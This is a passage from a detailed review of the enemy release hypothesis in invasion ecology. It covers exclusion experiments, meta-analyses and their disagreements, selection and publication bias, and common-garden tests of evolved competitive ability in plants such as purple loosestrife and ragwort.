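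Another pooled analysis measured how strongly enemies affect species in their native ranges, whether or not those species ever become invasive. Enemies had stronger effects in water than on land, with particularly weak effects on land plants and strong effects on marine organisms and freshwater plants. Yet almost all the experiments done in both native and introduced ranges concern land plants, so ecologists have tested enemy release most thoroughly in the group where they should least expect it. Enemy release may be more likely in invasive seaweeds, crabs and pondweeds.

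An average for all land plants does not rule out large effects on some of them, as the Costa Rican forest shows. Fast-growing plants, which Blumenthal argues suffer most from enemies, may also be unusually common among invaders.

The newest synthesis, from 2026, pooled 240 experiments on what limits introduced plants in their new ranges. Competition from native plants reduced their performance most. Aboveground enemies such as herbivores came second, and belowground enemies such as soil pathogens had no consistent effect. The results varied with the measure used (growth, survival, reproduction or population growth) and with how long the plants had been in the region. The few experiments that tested several of these obstacles together did not show that they generally reinforce one another.

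The finding on belowground enemies has two possible explanations. Soil pathogens may do little harm because the plants escaped the most harmful ones when they left their native range, as black cherry and knapweed seem to have done. Or helpful microbes may offset the harm in some soils but not in others. The finding on competition is a reason for caution about the fifth link. If native competitors are the main obstacle, a plant that escapes its herbivores may still be unable to spread until a plow, fire or flood removes the competitors.

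### How often the links hold

Researchers have tested six of the species above in both ranges. Tansy and goldenrod each had two separate experiments, one on insects and one on soil organisms, for a total of eight tests.

| Species and enemy removed | Did removal help at home? | Did it help abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| *Clidemia*, insects and fungi | Yes, but survival only in forest | No |
| Cheatgrass, rodents | Yes | No |
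| Tansy, insects | Yes, except beside goldenrod | No |
| Tansy, soil organisms | Yes | Yes, about equally |
| Goldenrod, insects | No | No |
| Goldenrod, soil organisms | Yes | No |
| Black cherry, soil organisms | Yes | Less than at home |
| Spotted knapweed, soil organisms | Yes | Less than at home |

The second link, that enemies mattered at home, held in seven of the eight tests. The third, that enemies abroad did not fully replace them, held in six of those seven; the exception was the test of tansy in soil. These results support enemy release more strongly than the comparisons with native neighbors do, but they probably overstate how common it is, because ecologists chose these species as notorious invaders and four of the eight tests relied on sterilized soil. Across introduced plants in general, the second link is probably weaker and local herbivores often do real harm.

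Researchers also cannot learn much from exclusion experiments about an advantage over natives unless they protect the native plants too. Norris-Tull describes a 2014 pesticide experiment in which Dawson and colleagues did this. All the plants gained weight, the introduced ones about as much as the natives, so enemies gave neither group an advantage at that site.

Hardly any experiments have directly tested the fourth link, that the population grows. Researchers weighed plants or counted survivors over a few seasons, but how much heavier plants or more seedlings increase a population depends on what else limits it. A rough calculation is possible for cheatgrass because it is an annual. If each plant leaves ten seeds on suitable ground and 10.4 percent of them establish, as in the open cages in Iran, the population would grow by 4 percent a year. Without rodents, 25.6 percent would establish,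 and the population would grow by 156 percent a year until it ran out of space. Under these assumptions, rodents could determine whether cheatgrass there stays scarce or becomes dominant.

The same calculation gives a growth rate of only 10 percent a year for the Great Basin, where 11 of 100 seeds established in the open cages. That is hardly faster than in Iran, even though rodents had no effect in the Great Basin. Fresher seed might have raised the figure. If not, cheatgrass must owe much of its success there to something the cage experiment did not measure, such as more seeds per plant or repeated disturbance of the native vegetation.

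## Whether enemy loss separates successful invaders from failed and harmless ones

All six species that researchers tested in both ranges were already successful invaders when the caging and spraying experiments began. Most of the species in the surveys were also successful invaders, because ecologists can count an introduced species' enemies only where it still lives. Many other species arrived, lost enemies on the way, and then died out or stayed scarce. If they lost as many enemies as the invaders did, enemy loss cannot explain why only the invaders succeeded.

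Suppose that 1,000 species reach a region and 50 of them become invasive. Of the 1,000, 900 have lost most of their enemies and 100 have kept them. The table compares two possible cases.

| | Invasive, of the 900 that lost enemies | Invasive, of the 100 that kept them | Share of the 50 invaders that lost enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy loss makes no difference | 45 (5%) | 5 (5%) | 90% |
| Enemy loss raises the chance about fivefold | 49 (5.4%) | 1 (1%) | 98% |

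In either world, an ecologist who studies only the 50 invaders will find that nearly all of them lost enemies, and could take this as strong support for the hypothesis. Telling the two worlds apart requires data on the other 950 species. Even in the second world, 851 of the 900 species that lost enemies did not become invasive. Enemy loss can therefore be nearly necessary for invasion and still be almost useless for predicting which species will invade.

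Failed introductions rarely leave a record. As Brian, van Kleunen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Plants That Evolved Under High Phylogenetic Diversity Have Higher Invasion Success*, a list of a country's wild plants does not show whether a missing species was introduced and failed or never arrived. To get around this, ecologists can study introductions for which someone recorded every attempt, or introduce the species themselves.

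### Wasps released against aphids

People who release insects to control pests usually record what they released, whether or not it survived. The released insects are introduced species too, so these records are good for testing whether enemy loss separates successful introductions from failed ones.

In *Enemy release of introduced parasitoids does not affect their establishment or success*, Kishinevsky, Ferrer-Suay and Ives compiled data on all the parasitoid wasps introduced into North America to control aphids. A parasitoid wasp lays its egg in a living aphid, and the larva eats the aphid from inside. The wasp has its own enemies, hyperparasitoids, insects whose larvae eat the parasitoid. The data cover 29 parasitoid species and 54 hyperparasitoid species, with 259 recorded pairings, or about nine hyperparasitoids per parasitoid.

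The introduced wasps had escaped some of their hyperparasitoids but not all. The number they had escaped made no detectable difference to whether they established in North America or controlled the aphids. Kishinevsky and colleagues suggest that many hyperparasitoids already live on both continents, perhaps because people accidentally carried them across, so the wasps had few to escape. The North American hyperparasitoids also included relatively more generalists.

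This is the most direct test of the selection problem, but it is small. Suppose 15 of the 29 wasps had escaped many enemies and had an 80 percent chance of establishing, while the other 14 had escaped few and had a 50 percent chance. A standard test would detect that difference only about four times in ten. The result therefore counts against a decisive effect of enemy loss, but not against a moderate one. Enemy release is also harder to measure for the failed wasps. They have no North American population in which to look for hyperparasitoids, so researchers have to estimate release from which of the wasps' known enemies live there, not from observed attacks.

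Other traits hardly predict which wasps establish either. *Traits across trophic levels interact to influence parasitoid establishment* analyzed 132 parasitoid species released against insect pests in North America between 1985 and 2018. It tested several traits of the wasps and the pests, including which stage of the host a wasp attacks. Only how many kinds of host a wasp attacks predicted establishment. Specialized wasps did better, but the relationship was weak. Chance, weather and the number of insects released may decide many cases, which would obscure any effect of enemies.

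### Live and sterile soil

Comparing invasive plants with introduced plants that stayed harmless is another way to approach the problem. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Invaders responded more positively to soil biota*, did this for soil organisms. They pooled 396 effect sizes from 29 studies that had grown plants in both live and sterilized soil, covering 103 species. For each comparison they calculated a log ratio:

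lnR = ln(growth in live soil) − ln(growth in sterile soil)

A positive value means that the plant grew better with the soil organisms than without them. The table converts the averages into percentages.

| Plants | Species | Growth in live soil compared with sterile soil | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 76 | 8% more | 1% more to 17% more |
| Introduced and invasive | 15 | 34% more | 1% less to 81% more |
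| Introduced, not invasive | 13 | 4% less | 23% less to 19% more |

(The species add up to 104 because Canada goldenrod is native in some of the studies and invasive in another.)

In the statistical model, the log ratio for invasive plants was 3.2 times that for native plants. It was also significantly higher than the log ratio for introduced plants that had not become invasive, which is the comparison that matters here. The 3.2 is a ratio of two modest effects, so it does not mean that invaders grew 3.2 times as large. The effect for invaders is based on 15 species, and its range of uncertainty includes zero.

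Enemy loss alone cannot explain why the invaders grew 34 percent better in live soil than in sterile soil. A plant that escaped every harmful soil organism would grow only as well in live soil as in sterile soil, so the invaders must also have had help from organisms such as mycorrhizal fungi. Like the sterilization experiments on single species, this comparison measures the combined effect of harmful and helpful organisms, so the invaders may have escaped their pathogens or found better partners. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate the two.

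The soil results do give a reason to think that enemies play some part. Invaders grew 44 percent less in live soil than in sterile soil when a native plant of the same genus had grown there before, and they did better in soil from more distant relatives. Shared pathogens would cause this pattern, but helpful fungi probably would not.

Comparing soils by which plant grew there before gives less support to the hypothesis. In soil where their own species had grown, invaders did 64 percent better than in sterile soil, whereas harmless introduced plants did 16 percent worse. But a new arrival's first seedlings grow in soil that native plants have occupied. There, invaders did 12 percent worse than in sterile soil (interval from 42 percent worse to 34 percent better), and harmless introduced plants did 20 percent worse. These data show no clear advantage for invaders when they are establishing.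 Their advantage appears mainly in soil they have already taken over, so it may help a successful plant form dense stands more than it determines which plants succeed.

### Damage and invasiveness across species

Mitchell and Power found that plants with fewer pathogens were more often listed as noxious weeds, which suggests that escape is associated with invasiveness. Carpenter and Cappuccino (2005) found a similar pattern for leaf damage in a survey of 39 introduced and 30 native plant species near Ottawa. The introduced plants had less damage than the native ones, and among the introduced plants, the highly invasive ones had less than those ranked as less invasive. Carpenter and Cappuccino noted that low damage might also mean that a plant contains strong chemicals unfamiliar to North American insects. Those chemicals could also help it spread in other ways, such as by protecting it from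 disease or harming its neighbors.

Schultheis, Berardi and Lau (2015), in *No release for the wicked*, found the opposite in a longer experiment. They planted 61 species in common gardens, including natives, invasive plants and introduced plants that had not become invasive, and recorded insect and mammal damage over three years. The invasive species had the most insect damage of the three groups. Schultheis and colleagues conclude that enemy release is not a general cause of invasiveness in the region they studied.

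Unlike the Ottawa survey, the gardens exposed all the plants to the same conditions and animals. But neither study measured damage while the invaders were spreading. Schultheis and colleagues found more damage on introduced species with larger ranges, so the invaders, like the widespread grasses in Clay's comparison, may have picked up many of their enemies after they spread. The result is much stronger evidence against the idea that invaders remain free of enemies than against the idea that freedom from enemies helped them at the start.

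*In poor taste* (Xirocostas, Slavich and colleagues, 2025) studied the 16 European plants that have far less leaf damage in Australia than at home, and found that none of ten defensive traits predicted how much damage a species had escaped. If enemy loss does help some species more than others, such traits might have shown in advance which ones. Insects might be expected to ignore tough, bitter or hairy leaves in any country, so plants with soft, nutritious leaves would have more to gain from a move. The traits measured included hairs, toughness, phenolic compounds (a large group of plant chemicals, many of which deter insects) and the ability to release cyanide. Combined scores for chemical, physical and total defense did not predict the escaped damage either.

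With 16 species, a simple correlation test would usually miss a trait that accounted for less than about a quarter of the variation, so weaker links remain possible. The selection problem also applies, because any poorly defended plants that failed to escape their enemies and died out in Australia could not appear in the sample. Still, the finding fits poorly with Blumenthal's argument that fast-growing, poorly defended plants gain most from leaving their enemies behind, because some of the ten traits, such as leaf mass per area, are the ones ecologists normally use to identify such plants. However, the study measured differences in damage, and the same difference could benefit a plant with weak defenses more.

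### Species that arrive as better competitors

Another possibility is that successful invaders were strong competitors before they left home. Jason Fridley and Dov Sax called this the evolutionary imbalance hypothesis. They argued that natural selection adapts species more closely to their environment where populations have more genetic variation, competition is more intense, and conditions have stayed stable for many generations. A species from such a region should therefore do well when people introduce it to a region with similar conditions but weaker competitors. The hypothesis can explain why so many species fail even after losing their enemies, because they would still be poor competitors.

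Earlier tests counted how many species from each region had naturalized elsewhere. Such counts cannot easily separate competitive ability from opportunity. If people carry 1,000 species out of one region and 100 out of another, and 5 percent of each group naturalize, the first region supplies ten times as many naturalized species even though its plants are no more competitive.

Brian and colleagues avoided this by combining three experiments in which researchers sowed or planted 166 species, 64 native to the region and 102 non-native, in Central European grassland. Because the researchers had introduced every species themselves, they knew which ones failed. They tilled half of the plots beforehand, to a depth of 5 to 15 centimeters, which kills some of the resident plants and makes room for new ones.

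Brian and colleagues used the phylogenetic diversity of each species' native range to estimate how much competition the species had evolved with. Phylogenetic diversity is the total length of the branches on the evolutionary tree that connects a region's native plants. Ten plants from ten families have much more of it than ten grasses, which are close relatives. The researchers corrected for area because larger regions contain more species without necessarily being more competitive.

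Species from more diverse regions were more likely to survive the first year. They established in similar numbers in tilled and untilled plots, whereas species from less diverse regions did worse without tilling. In the one experiment with detailed records of the resident plants, the sown species survived into the second year in untilled plots only if they came from more diverse regions than the average resident.

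The native species had not escaped their enemies by moving, yet they showed the same advantage as the introduced ones. Knowing whether a species was native added little to the predictions, but it should have added more if enemy release gave introduced plants a large early advantage. Without the native species, the two hypotheses would have been hard to separate, because a region with more kinds of plants probably also has more kinds of specialist enemies to leave behind.

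The advantage did not clearly last. Among species that survived into the second year, those from diverse regions did not have more surviving plants. In the experiment that recorded flowering, none of the sown plants flowered in untilled plots, so there was no evidence that any species reproduced in undisturbed grassland. Brian and colleagues also could not show that the newcomers displaced any residents. King's College London's *Scientists uncover evolutionary edge behind plant invasions* (2026), which announced the study, says that getting established often decides whether an invasion succeeds. That may be true, but cheatgrass and goldenrod became pests by dominating large areas, which takes more than getting established.

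Species from diverse regions tended to have heavier seeds and leaves with more nitrogen and less dry matter, traits typical of plants that establish easily and grow fast. But in separate greenhouse tests, they were not significantly better competitors. Their advantage may therefore come more from large seeds and rapid growth than from suppressing their neighbors.

Rapid growth also explains the results of *Exotic plants accumulate and share herbivores yet dominate communities via rapid growth*, in which introduced plants dominated despite carrying more herbivores than native ones. The researchers set up 160 small grassland communities from 39 plant species and 20 species of plant-eating invertebrates. They surveyed the plants for herbivores eight times in a year and used DNA from the animals' vomit and droppings to identify what each had eaten, according to Bioprotection Aotearoa (2021),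 a New Zealand research center. In these communities, at least, the introduced plants did not need to escape their enemies to succeed.

Competitive strength and escape from enemies could also work together, but Brian and colleagues could test this only in part. In one experiment, they protected half of the plots with cages of insect netting, and the advantage of species from diverse regions did not clearly depend on the netting. But netting does not keep out soil pathogens, and they did not measure how many enemies each introduced species had lost.

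## What pooled studies show, and why they disagree

Individual studies of the hypothesis have produced conflicting results, so ecologists have repeatedly tried to pool them. Heger and Jeschke list 38 reviews and meta-analyses from 2001 to 2023. The reviewers read much of the same literature, yet some call the hypothesis well supported and others say it fails. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they counted.

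### Counting studies for and against

Of the 25 studies Colautti and colleagues tallied, 60 percent supported the hypothesis, but only four of the 13 community comparisons did. Four others found the opposite, and five found no clear difference.

The four community studies that supported the hypothesis each compared a single pair of plant species, and none of the six community studies that covered 30 or more species supported it. This fits Colautti and colleagues' suspicion that ecologists tend to look for enemy release where they already expect it.

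Jeschke and Heger (2018), in *Invasion Biology*, tallied a much larger collection of 163 studies containing 248 tests. They sorted the tests into a hierarchy, with the general hypothesis at the top and narrower statements below it, such as "invaders are released from enemies" and "invaders show enhanced performance if released from enemies". They used both effect size and statistical significance to judge whether each test supported a statement, questioned it or left it undecided. Forty percent of the studies supported the general hypothesis, 26 percent questioned it, and the rest left it undecided.

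The result of a tally depends on the counting rule, even with the same evidence. Jeschke and Heger combined all the tests in a study into one verdict. Ryo, Jeschke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning with the hierarchy‐of‐hypotheses (HoH) approach discovers novel pattern*, counted the 248 tests in the same 163 studies separately and got 105 in favor, 101 against and 42 inconsistent. The share against was 41 percent, up from 26 percent when counted by study. If a study finds that an introduced fish has escaped one parasite but not two others, counting by test adds one result for the hypothesis and two against, while counting by study adds one undecided result.

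### Measuring the size of the difference

A tally can also count a study too small to detect a difference as evidence that there was none. Meijer, Schilthuizen and colleagues (2016) tried to avoid this in *A review and meta-analysis of the enemy release hypothesis* by pooling effect sizes. They covered only plants and plant-eating insects, and gathered 68 datasets from 44 articles, covering more than 700 plant species. Each dataset recorded the number of insect species on the plants, the number of individual insects, or the amount of damage. The analysis needed at least two plant species on each side of a comparison, which ruled out 26 datasets.

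The table gives the pooled effects in standard deviations, with 95 percent confidence intervals where available. A positive number means more insects or damage on native plants, or on the same plants in their native range.

| What researchers measured | Native plants versus introduced neighbors | Native range versus introduced range |
|---|---|---|
| Insect species | 0.67 (0.46 to 0.89), 16 datasets | 1.59 (−0.19 to 3.37), 4 datasets |
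| Individual insects | 0.29, not clearly different from zero, 10 datasets | 0.58 (0.05 to 1.10), 4 datasets |
| Damage | 0.91 (−1.89 to 3.70), 8 datasets | 4 datasets of one plant species each, too few to pool |

The best-supported result is that introduced plants host fewer insect species than the native plants around them. All 16 datasets showed this difference, but it was statistically significant in only three. A reviewer who counted significant results would therefore have found little support, even though the pooled difference is about six times its standard error.

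Meijer and colleagues report no significant difference in damage between native and introduced plants, but the interval runs from much more damage on introduced plants to much more on natives, so the data can't rule out a substantial difference in either direction. One dataset, with two native and four introduced species, had an effect of more than ten standard deviations, probably because the few species in each group happened to vary little. Dividing by a tiny standard deviation makes even a small difference look huge. All four plants whose damage researchers had measured in both ranges suffered more in their native range.

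A 2006 meta-analysis of plants and their herbivores also found that plants have fewer insect species in their introduced range. The missing insects were disproportionately specialists and species that feed on flowers, fruits or seeds. But it found more damage on native plants than on their introduced relatives, whereas Meijer and colleagues found no clear difference. The 2006 analysis compared natives only with invasive plants of the same genus, which may partly explain why the results differ. Meijer and colleagues object that it covered few plant species and combined data from very different methods, from anecdotal observations to years of fieldwork.

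A plant can have fewer insect species feeding on it without having fewer insects or less damage. If 30 insect species each eat 1 percent of a plant's leaves at home, and three species each eat 10 percent abroad, the plant has 90 percent fewer enemy species abroad but still loses 30 percent of its leaves. A meta-analysis of species numbers would show strong release for this plant, while one of damage would show none.

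### Less enemy pressure and little measured benefit

*How strong is enemy release?* (2023), a preprint by Zeng, Schembri and colleagues, is broader than either plant meta-analysis. It includes 691 measurements of enemy release in plants, animals and algae, on land and in water. In 311 biogeographic comparisons, species had on average 30 percent as much enemy pressure in their introduced range as in their native range. In 380 community comparisons, introduced species had on average 57 percent as much enemy pressure as native species of the same genus.

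The two percentages should be similar if introduced and native species suffered about equally from enemies at home. One explanation for the difference is that ecologists have searched harder for enemies in native ranges, which inflates the home figure. Another is that they tend to run biogeographic comparisons on species that had unusually many enemies at home. The two averages also come from different sets of species, so the gap between them may mean little.

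Neither average is a good prediction for a particular species. In 36 percent of the comparisons, the introduced population had more enemy pressure.

Both averages appear to support the hypothesis strongly, but other reviewers have concluded that the evidence is mostly against it. Zeng and colleagues' breakdown of their results explains much of this disagreement. Release was strong when they compared the number of enemy species, intermediate when they compared damage, and not statistically significant when they compared the hosts' fitness (survival, growth or reproduction).

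Jeschke and Heger found the same gradient by a different method. They found support for the claim that invaders are released from enemies in 48 percent of studies, and in 60 percent of those that compared native and introduced ranges. Only 24 percent of studies supported the claim that released invaders perform better, while 54 percent cast doubt on it. Among studies that compared the performance of introduced species with that of natives, 72 percent cast doubt on it.

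A large fall in enemy pressure can produce a gain that is hard to detect. Suppose that insects eat 10 percent of a plant's seeds at home and 3 percent abroad. This 70 percent fall matches the average in Zeng and colleagues' biogeographic comparisons. Seed survival rises from 90 to 97 percent, a gain of about 8 percent. If seed production typically varies among plants by 40 percent of the average, an ecologist would need roughly 400 plants in each range for an 80 percent chance of detecting that gain. A plant that lost most of its seeds at home would gain far more from the same 70 percent fall.

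Two reviews that measured different outcomes can therefore both be right. Parker and colleagues' synthesis of herbivore removal and the 2026 synthesis of 240 experiments both pooled measures of how plants fared, so neither conflicts with the finding that introduced species have fewer enemies.

However, these percentages are weaker evidence against a benefit than they appear, because only five of the 163 studies compared introduced species' performance with and without enemies. Most of the others compared ranges or species that differ in soil, climate and growth rate as well as in enemies. A species could benefit from release and still perform no better than its neighbors. Jeschke and Heger suggest narrowing the hypothesis to the claim that invaders perform better if released from specialist enemies, because the evidence that invaders escape specialists is comparatively strong. They had found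 no study that tested this narrower claim.

Their collection also includes 15 studies that compared invasive species with introduced species that were not invasive. The results of 12 cast doubt on enemy release as an explanation for why only some introduced species become invasive. Jeschke and Heger advise caution because some researchers call a species invasive only if it does ecological harm, while others do so if it is common and spreading.

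### Which studies ecologists run and publish

Publication bias can inflate a pooled estimate. If the only published datasets on insect species had been the three that were statistically significant on their own, the pooled difference between native and introduced plants would have been about 0.85 standard deviations instead of 0.67.

A common sign of publication bias is that small studies report larger effects than big ones, because a small study needs a large effect to reach significance and may otherwise go unpublished. In the data that Meijer and colleagues collected, the average effect was 1.16 standard deviations in the nine datasets with 12 or fewer plant species, and 0.60 in the seven with more than 20. Chance could explain some of the gap, because the small datasets are very imprecise, and they may also cover more notorious invaders. Weighting limits their influence on the pooled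 estimate. The largest dataset, with 151 plant species, has an effect of 0.77 and accounts for more than a third of that estimate. Publication bias alone is therefore unlikely to explain the shortage of insect species on introduced plants.

Publication bias can also change over time. Jeschke and colleagues reported in 2012 that support for the hypothesis was declining. The usual explanation is that supportive results are easy to publish while a hypothesis is new, and contrary results become interesting once it is famous. Enemy release was famous by the late 2010s. In a survey of 357 invasion biologists, 42 percent named it among the three invasion hypotheses they knew best, more than named any other.

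Jeschke and Heger think that support for the hypothesis has continued to decline, but the change in their data is slight. Of the 111 studies in their older collection, 42 percent were supportive. Adding 52 newer studies lowered the figure to 40 percent, which implies that 18 or 19 of the new ones, or about 36 percent, were supportive. With only 52 new studies, the difference between 42 and 36 percent could easily be chance.

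Method makes a larger difference. Observational studies tended to support the hypothesis and experiments tended to question it. Jeschke and Heger saw a similar pattern when they analyzed enemy pressure and performance separately, so the split doesn't seem to arise only because observers usually count enemies while experimenters more often measure performance. They suggest that other field conditions, such as plentiful resources, may strengthen release, and they recommend testing the hypothesis in the field with at least ten introduced species.

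That advice rests partly on their finding that studies of many species were more supportive of the hypothesis, whereas the community comparisons that Colautti and colleagues collected showed the opposite pattern. In Jeschke and Heger's data, support was linked to species number only among observational studies, which covered 21.6 species on average, compared with 5.8 for experiments. Large observational studies include surveys built from published records, where uneven searching can make introduced species look freer of enemies than they are. More such surveys would repeat the error, so field experiments on many species would be a better remedy.

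Most of the evidence also comes from plants and from studies on land. Of Jeschke and Heger's 163 studies, 122 concerned plants and 135 took place on land, with 14 in freshwater and 14 in the sea. They found no significant difference in support among plants, vertebrates and invertebrates, but with only 19 studies of vertebrates and 19 of invertebrates, they could have missed one. Zeng and colleagues found stronger release in mollusks and fish, and weaker release in insects and algae.

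Individual animal studies disagree as much as plant studies do. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Plant–Insect Interactions in Biological Invasions*, cite a study in which researchers found leeches on invasive freshwater turtles only one-eighteenth as often as on native turtles, after the two had lived together for ten years. They also cite a global survey in which a parasitic wasp attacked roughly 4 to 7 percent of invasive harlequin ladybirds, about the same share as of native ladybirds.

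### Leaving out the context

Two teams can pool sound studies and still reach different averages if their studies cover different mixtures of species. Suppose that introduced plants without close native relatives suffer 30 percent as much damage as native plants, and that those with close native relatives suffer as much as native plants. One team pools 15 studies of plants without relatives and five of plants with them. Averaging the log ratios and converting back, it reports that introduced plants suffer 41 percent as much damage as natives. Another team pools five studies of plants without relatives and 15 of plants with them, and reports 74 percent. Neither team has made an error, but neither average describes any plant in the data. Recording which plants had close native relatives would explain the difference.

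Brian and Catford re-analyzed a recent synthesis to demonstrate the problem. They think such omissions are a main reason findings about enemy release look inconsistent. Meijer and colleagues, for instance, could not account for how long each plant had been in its new range, although they expected plants to gain insects over time.

Some conditions that change the effect of enemies are easy to overlook because they vary within a single experiment. Li and colleagues describe a study in which larvae of the invasive African fig fly gained a competitive advantage when parasitoid wasps were present, but only when the larvae were crowded. Averaging the results for crowded and uncrowded larvae would give a weak effect that occurred in neither group.

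Ryo and colleagues searched for overlooked contexts with a decision tree, an algorithm that repeatedly splits a collection into the groups that differ most. They gave it nine attributes of each test, including the habitat, the continent, the kind of enemy and the number of species. The algorithm first split the tests by type of comparison, and comparisons between ranges were more supportive of the hypothesis than the rest. It then identified Asia, which had not featured in earlier reviews. More than 80 percent of the tests involving Asia supported the hypothesis, whether the species had arrived in Asia or come from it.

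Ryo and colleagues have no explanation for this and acknowledge that it may be chance. The Asian group contained only 26 tests, and an algorithm that searches through nine attributes will sometimes find a meaningless pattern. Testing whether Asia differs would require studies that weren't used to find the pattern.

The table lists the main syntheses by the question each addressed.

| Synthesis | Question | Data | Result |
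|---|---|---|---|
| Colautti and colleagues | How many studies support the hypothesis? | 25 studies | 60% supportive overall, but only 4 of 13 community comparisons |
| Plant meta-analysis of 2006 | Do introduced plants have fewer insect species and less damage? | Published studies of plants and their herbivores | Fewer insect species than at home; less damage than native relatives, but only marginally less than at home |
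| Meijer and colleagues | Do introduced plants have fewer insects and less damage? | 68 datasets, more than 700 plant species | Fewer insect species than native neighbors; damage unclear |
| Jeschke and Heger | Which parts of the hypothesis have support? | 163 studies, 248 tests | Release from enemies 48% supportive; better performance 24% |
| Zeng and colleagues | How much does enemy pressure fall? | 691 measurements | 30% of the home level and 57% of the natives' level; no significant gain in fitness |

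## Common-garden tests of whether introduced plants evolve to compete better

A plant may need many generations to gain the full benefit of losing its enemies. Defenses such as tannins and tough leaves use resources that could otherwise go into growth. Where the insects they protect against are missing, natural selection should favor plants that put less into defense and grow larger. Bernd Blossey and Rolf Nötzold published this idea in 1995 as the evolution of increased competitive ability, or EICA. It is the inherited form of compensatory release, and it might explain why many introduced plants attract little notice for decades before they spread.

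For introduced plants to evolve to compete better by reducing their defenses, those defenses must use resources that could otherwise go to growth, and the enemies they deter must be missing or scarce. Plants must also differ genetically in how much they put into defense, or selection cannot change it. Finally, the resources a plant saves must make it a better competitor, not just a larger plant in a pot.

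Suppose that a well-defended plant uses 15 percent of its resources for defense and loses 10 percent of the rest to insects, while a poorly defended one uses 5 percent and loses 40 percent. At home, the well-defended plant has 77 percent of its resources left for growth and seeds (0.85 × 0.90), and the poorly defended one has 57 percent (0.95 × 0.60). If insects in the new range do a tenth as much damage, the figures become 84 and 91 percent, so the poorly defended plant leaves about 8 percent more seeds per generation. If it starts as 1 percent of the population and each type breeds true, it will make up half after about 57 generations. That could take an annual weed about 57 years, but a tree that takes ten years to flower would need almost six centuries.

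Selection of this kind occurs. Felker-Quinn, Schweitzer and Bailey (2013), in *Meta-analysis reveals evolution in invasive plant species*, cite an experiment in which researchers used insecticide to keep insects off evening primrose, and certain defensive compounds became less common in the population within a few generations. The same change is harder to establish in invasive plants because it would have happened before anyone was measuring. Ecologists therefore use common gardens to compare the size, defenses and competitive ability of plants from their native and introduced ranges.

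### Purple loosestrife

Blossey and Nötzold tested their idea on purple loosestrife, a European plant that has taken over wetlands in the United States and Canada. They grew plants from Ithaca, New York, and Lucelle, Switzerland, from seed for two years at the university in Kiel, Germany. The American plants grew taller and heavier than the Swiss ones and were less resistant to a root-feeding weevil from the native range.

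The result matches the prediction for growth and defense, but the experiment compared only one population from each continent, and any two European populations might differ as much. For this reason, Felker-Quinn and colleagues later excluded studies with fewer than two populations per range from their meta-analysis.

Blossey and Tony Willis then ran parallel experiments in the United States and Britain. The American plants were on average about 30 percent taller and 30 percent heavier than the European ones, according to Down To Earth's *Weed menace* (1997). But Willis, Thomas and Lawton (1999), in *Is the increased vigour of invasive weeds explained by a trade-off*, found no significant difference in resistance to herbivores between plants from the two ranges. European leaves did contain more phenolics, as EICA predicts, but the amounts were so low in both groups that they probably do little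 to protect loosestrife. Willis and colleagues concluded that a trade-off between growth and defense did not explain the plant's vigor abroad.

Plants from the introduced range were not always larger than those from the native range. Edwards, Květ and Adams (2007), in *Competitive abilities of native European and non-native North American populations*, grew loosestrife from both continents for three years at several levels of water and nutrients. They found few significant differences in height or number of stems, and in most cases none in competitive ability. The North American plants flowered later, which suggests they had adapted to a different climate or day length.

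The best evidence for EICA in loosestrife comes from a research group at the University of Tübingen. The group planted American and European loosestrife in natural European populations, where every native above-ground herbivore could reach them (Institute of Evolution and Ecology, *Evolution of Increased Competitive Ability (EICA) in Lythrum salicaria*). The American plants suffered more leaf damage but still grew much larger. They seem to tolerate damage well rather than prevent it.

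The differences were stronger in a second generation, which the group raised from parents grown under the same conditions. Seeds carry resources from the mother plant, so a plant in a rich American marsh may give its seeds a better start regardless of their genes. If the mothers' surroundings had caused the size difference, it should have shrunk in the second generation.

In *A Comprehensive Test of Evolutionarily Increased Competitive Ability* (2014), Srijana Joshi and colleagues tested competition directly. They measured both how much a plant suppresses its neighbor (competitive effect) and how well it copes with being suppressed (competitive response). When loosestrife grew against loosestrife, American and European plants did equally well on both measures. When they grew against stinging nettle, a vigorous plant found on both continents, the American plants did better on both, as measured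 by weight and seeds.

The result therefore depended on which plant the neighbor was. Joshi and colleagues argue that competition with other species is the fairer test, because an invader has to displace other species to take over a community. That seems right for the enemy release hypothesis, but a single nettle species is weak evidence for a claim about American wetlands.

### Losing costly defenses and keeping cheap ones

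The evolution of increased competitive ability (EICA) hypothesis, as Blossey and Nötzold stated it, assumes that introduced plants have almost no herbivores. But most introduced plants escape specialist herbivores while still encountering generalists. Müller-Schärer, Schaffner and Steinger therefore proposed, in *Evolution in invasive plants* (2004), what ecologists now call the shifting defense hypothesis, which predicts that some defenses will weaken while others stay the same or strengthen.

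The argument depends on a difference between two groups of plant chemicals. Toxins such as alkaloids work at low concentrations, so the plant needs few resources to make them. They deter generalists, but adapted specialists may tolerate them, use them to find the plant, or store them in their own bodies as protection. For example, the Glanville fritillary, a specialist butterfly, lays more eggs on ribwort plantains with high levels of certain toxins, and caterpillars on those plants are less likely to die from parasites. Digestibility reducers such as tannins and lignin work only in large amounts, because they make the whole leaf poorer food. Making them slows the plant's growth, but they also work against specialists that have adapted to the toxins.

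In the native range, specialists select for lower toxin levels and generalists for higher ones, so levels should be intermediate. Without specialists, toxins no longer attract enemies and should increase. Digestibility reducers should decrease because they have lost their main benefit but still take resources to produce.

Whether a plant benefits from losing its defenses depends on how much of its resources they use. In the earlier calculation, if the well-defended plant used only 6 percent of its resources for defense instead of 15, it would have 93 percent left in the new range, compared with 91 percent for the poorly defended plant. A defense that used so little would be worth keeping even if enemies did only a tenth of their usual damage.

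Ragwort, a European weed that poisons livestock, fits this account well. Joshi and Vrieling (2005), in *The enemy release and EICA hypothesis revisited*, grew plants from 13 native populations and 16 populations introduced to North America, Australia and New Zealand. The leaves of introduced plants contained 3.84 milligrams of alkaloids per gram of dry weight, 90 percent more than the 2.02 milligrams in native plants. Introduced plants were better protected against generalist insects but less protected against specialists adapted to the alkaloids. They also grew larger and produced more flowers.

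The same division might also appear in the timing of defense. Plants have some defenses all the time and produce others only after an attack. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Trade-offs in non-native plant herbivore defences enhance performance*, found that non-native plants had weaker permanent defenses than natives but stronger ones after attack, and that plants with a stronger response to attack grew more. Where enemies are few, a plant that makes its defenses only after an attack saves resources and keeps some protection.

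### What the pooled garden tests show

Felker-Quinn and colleagues pooled 347 comparisons from 27 studies that grew plants from the native and introduced ranges together. They divided the evolution of increased competitive ability (EICA) hypothesis into six predictions about plants from the introduced range.

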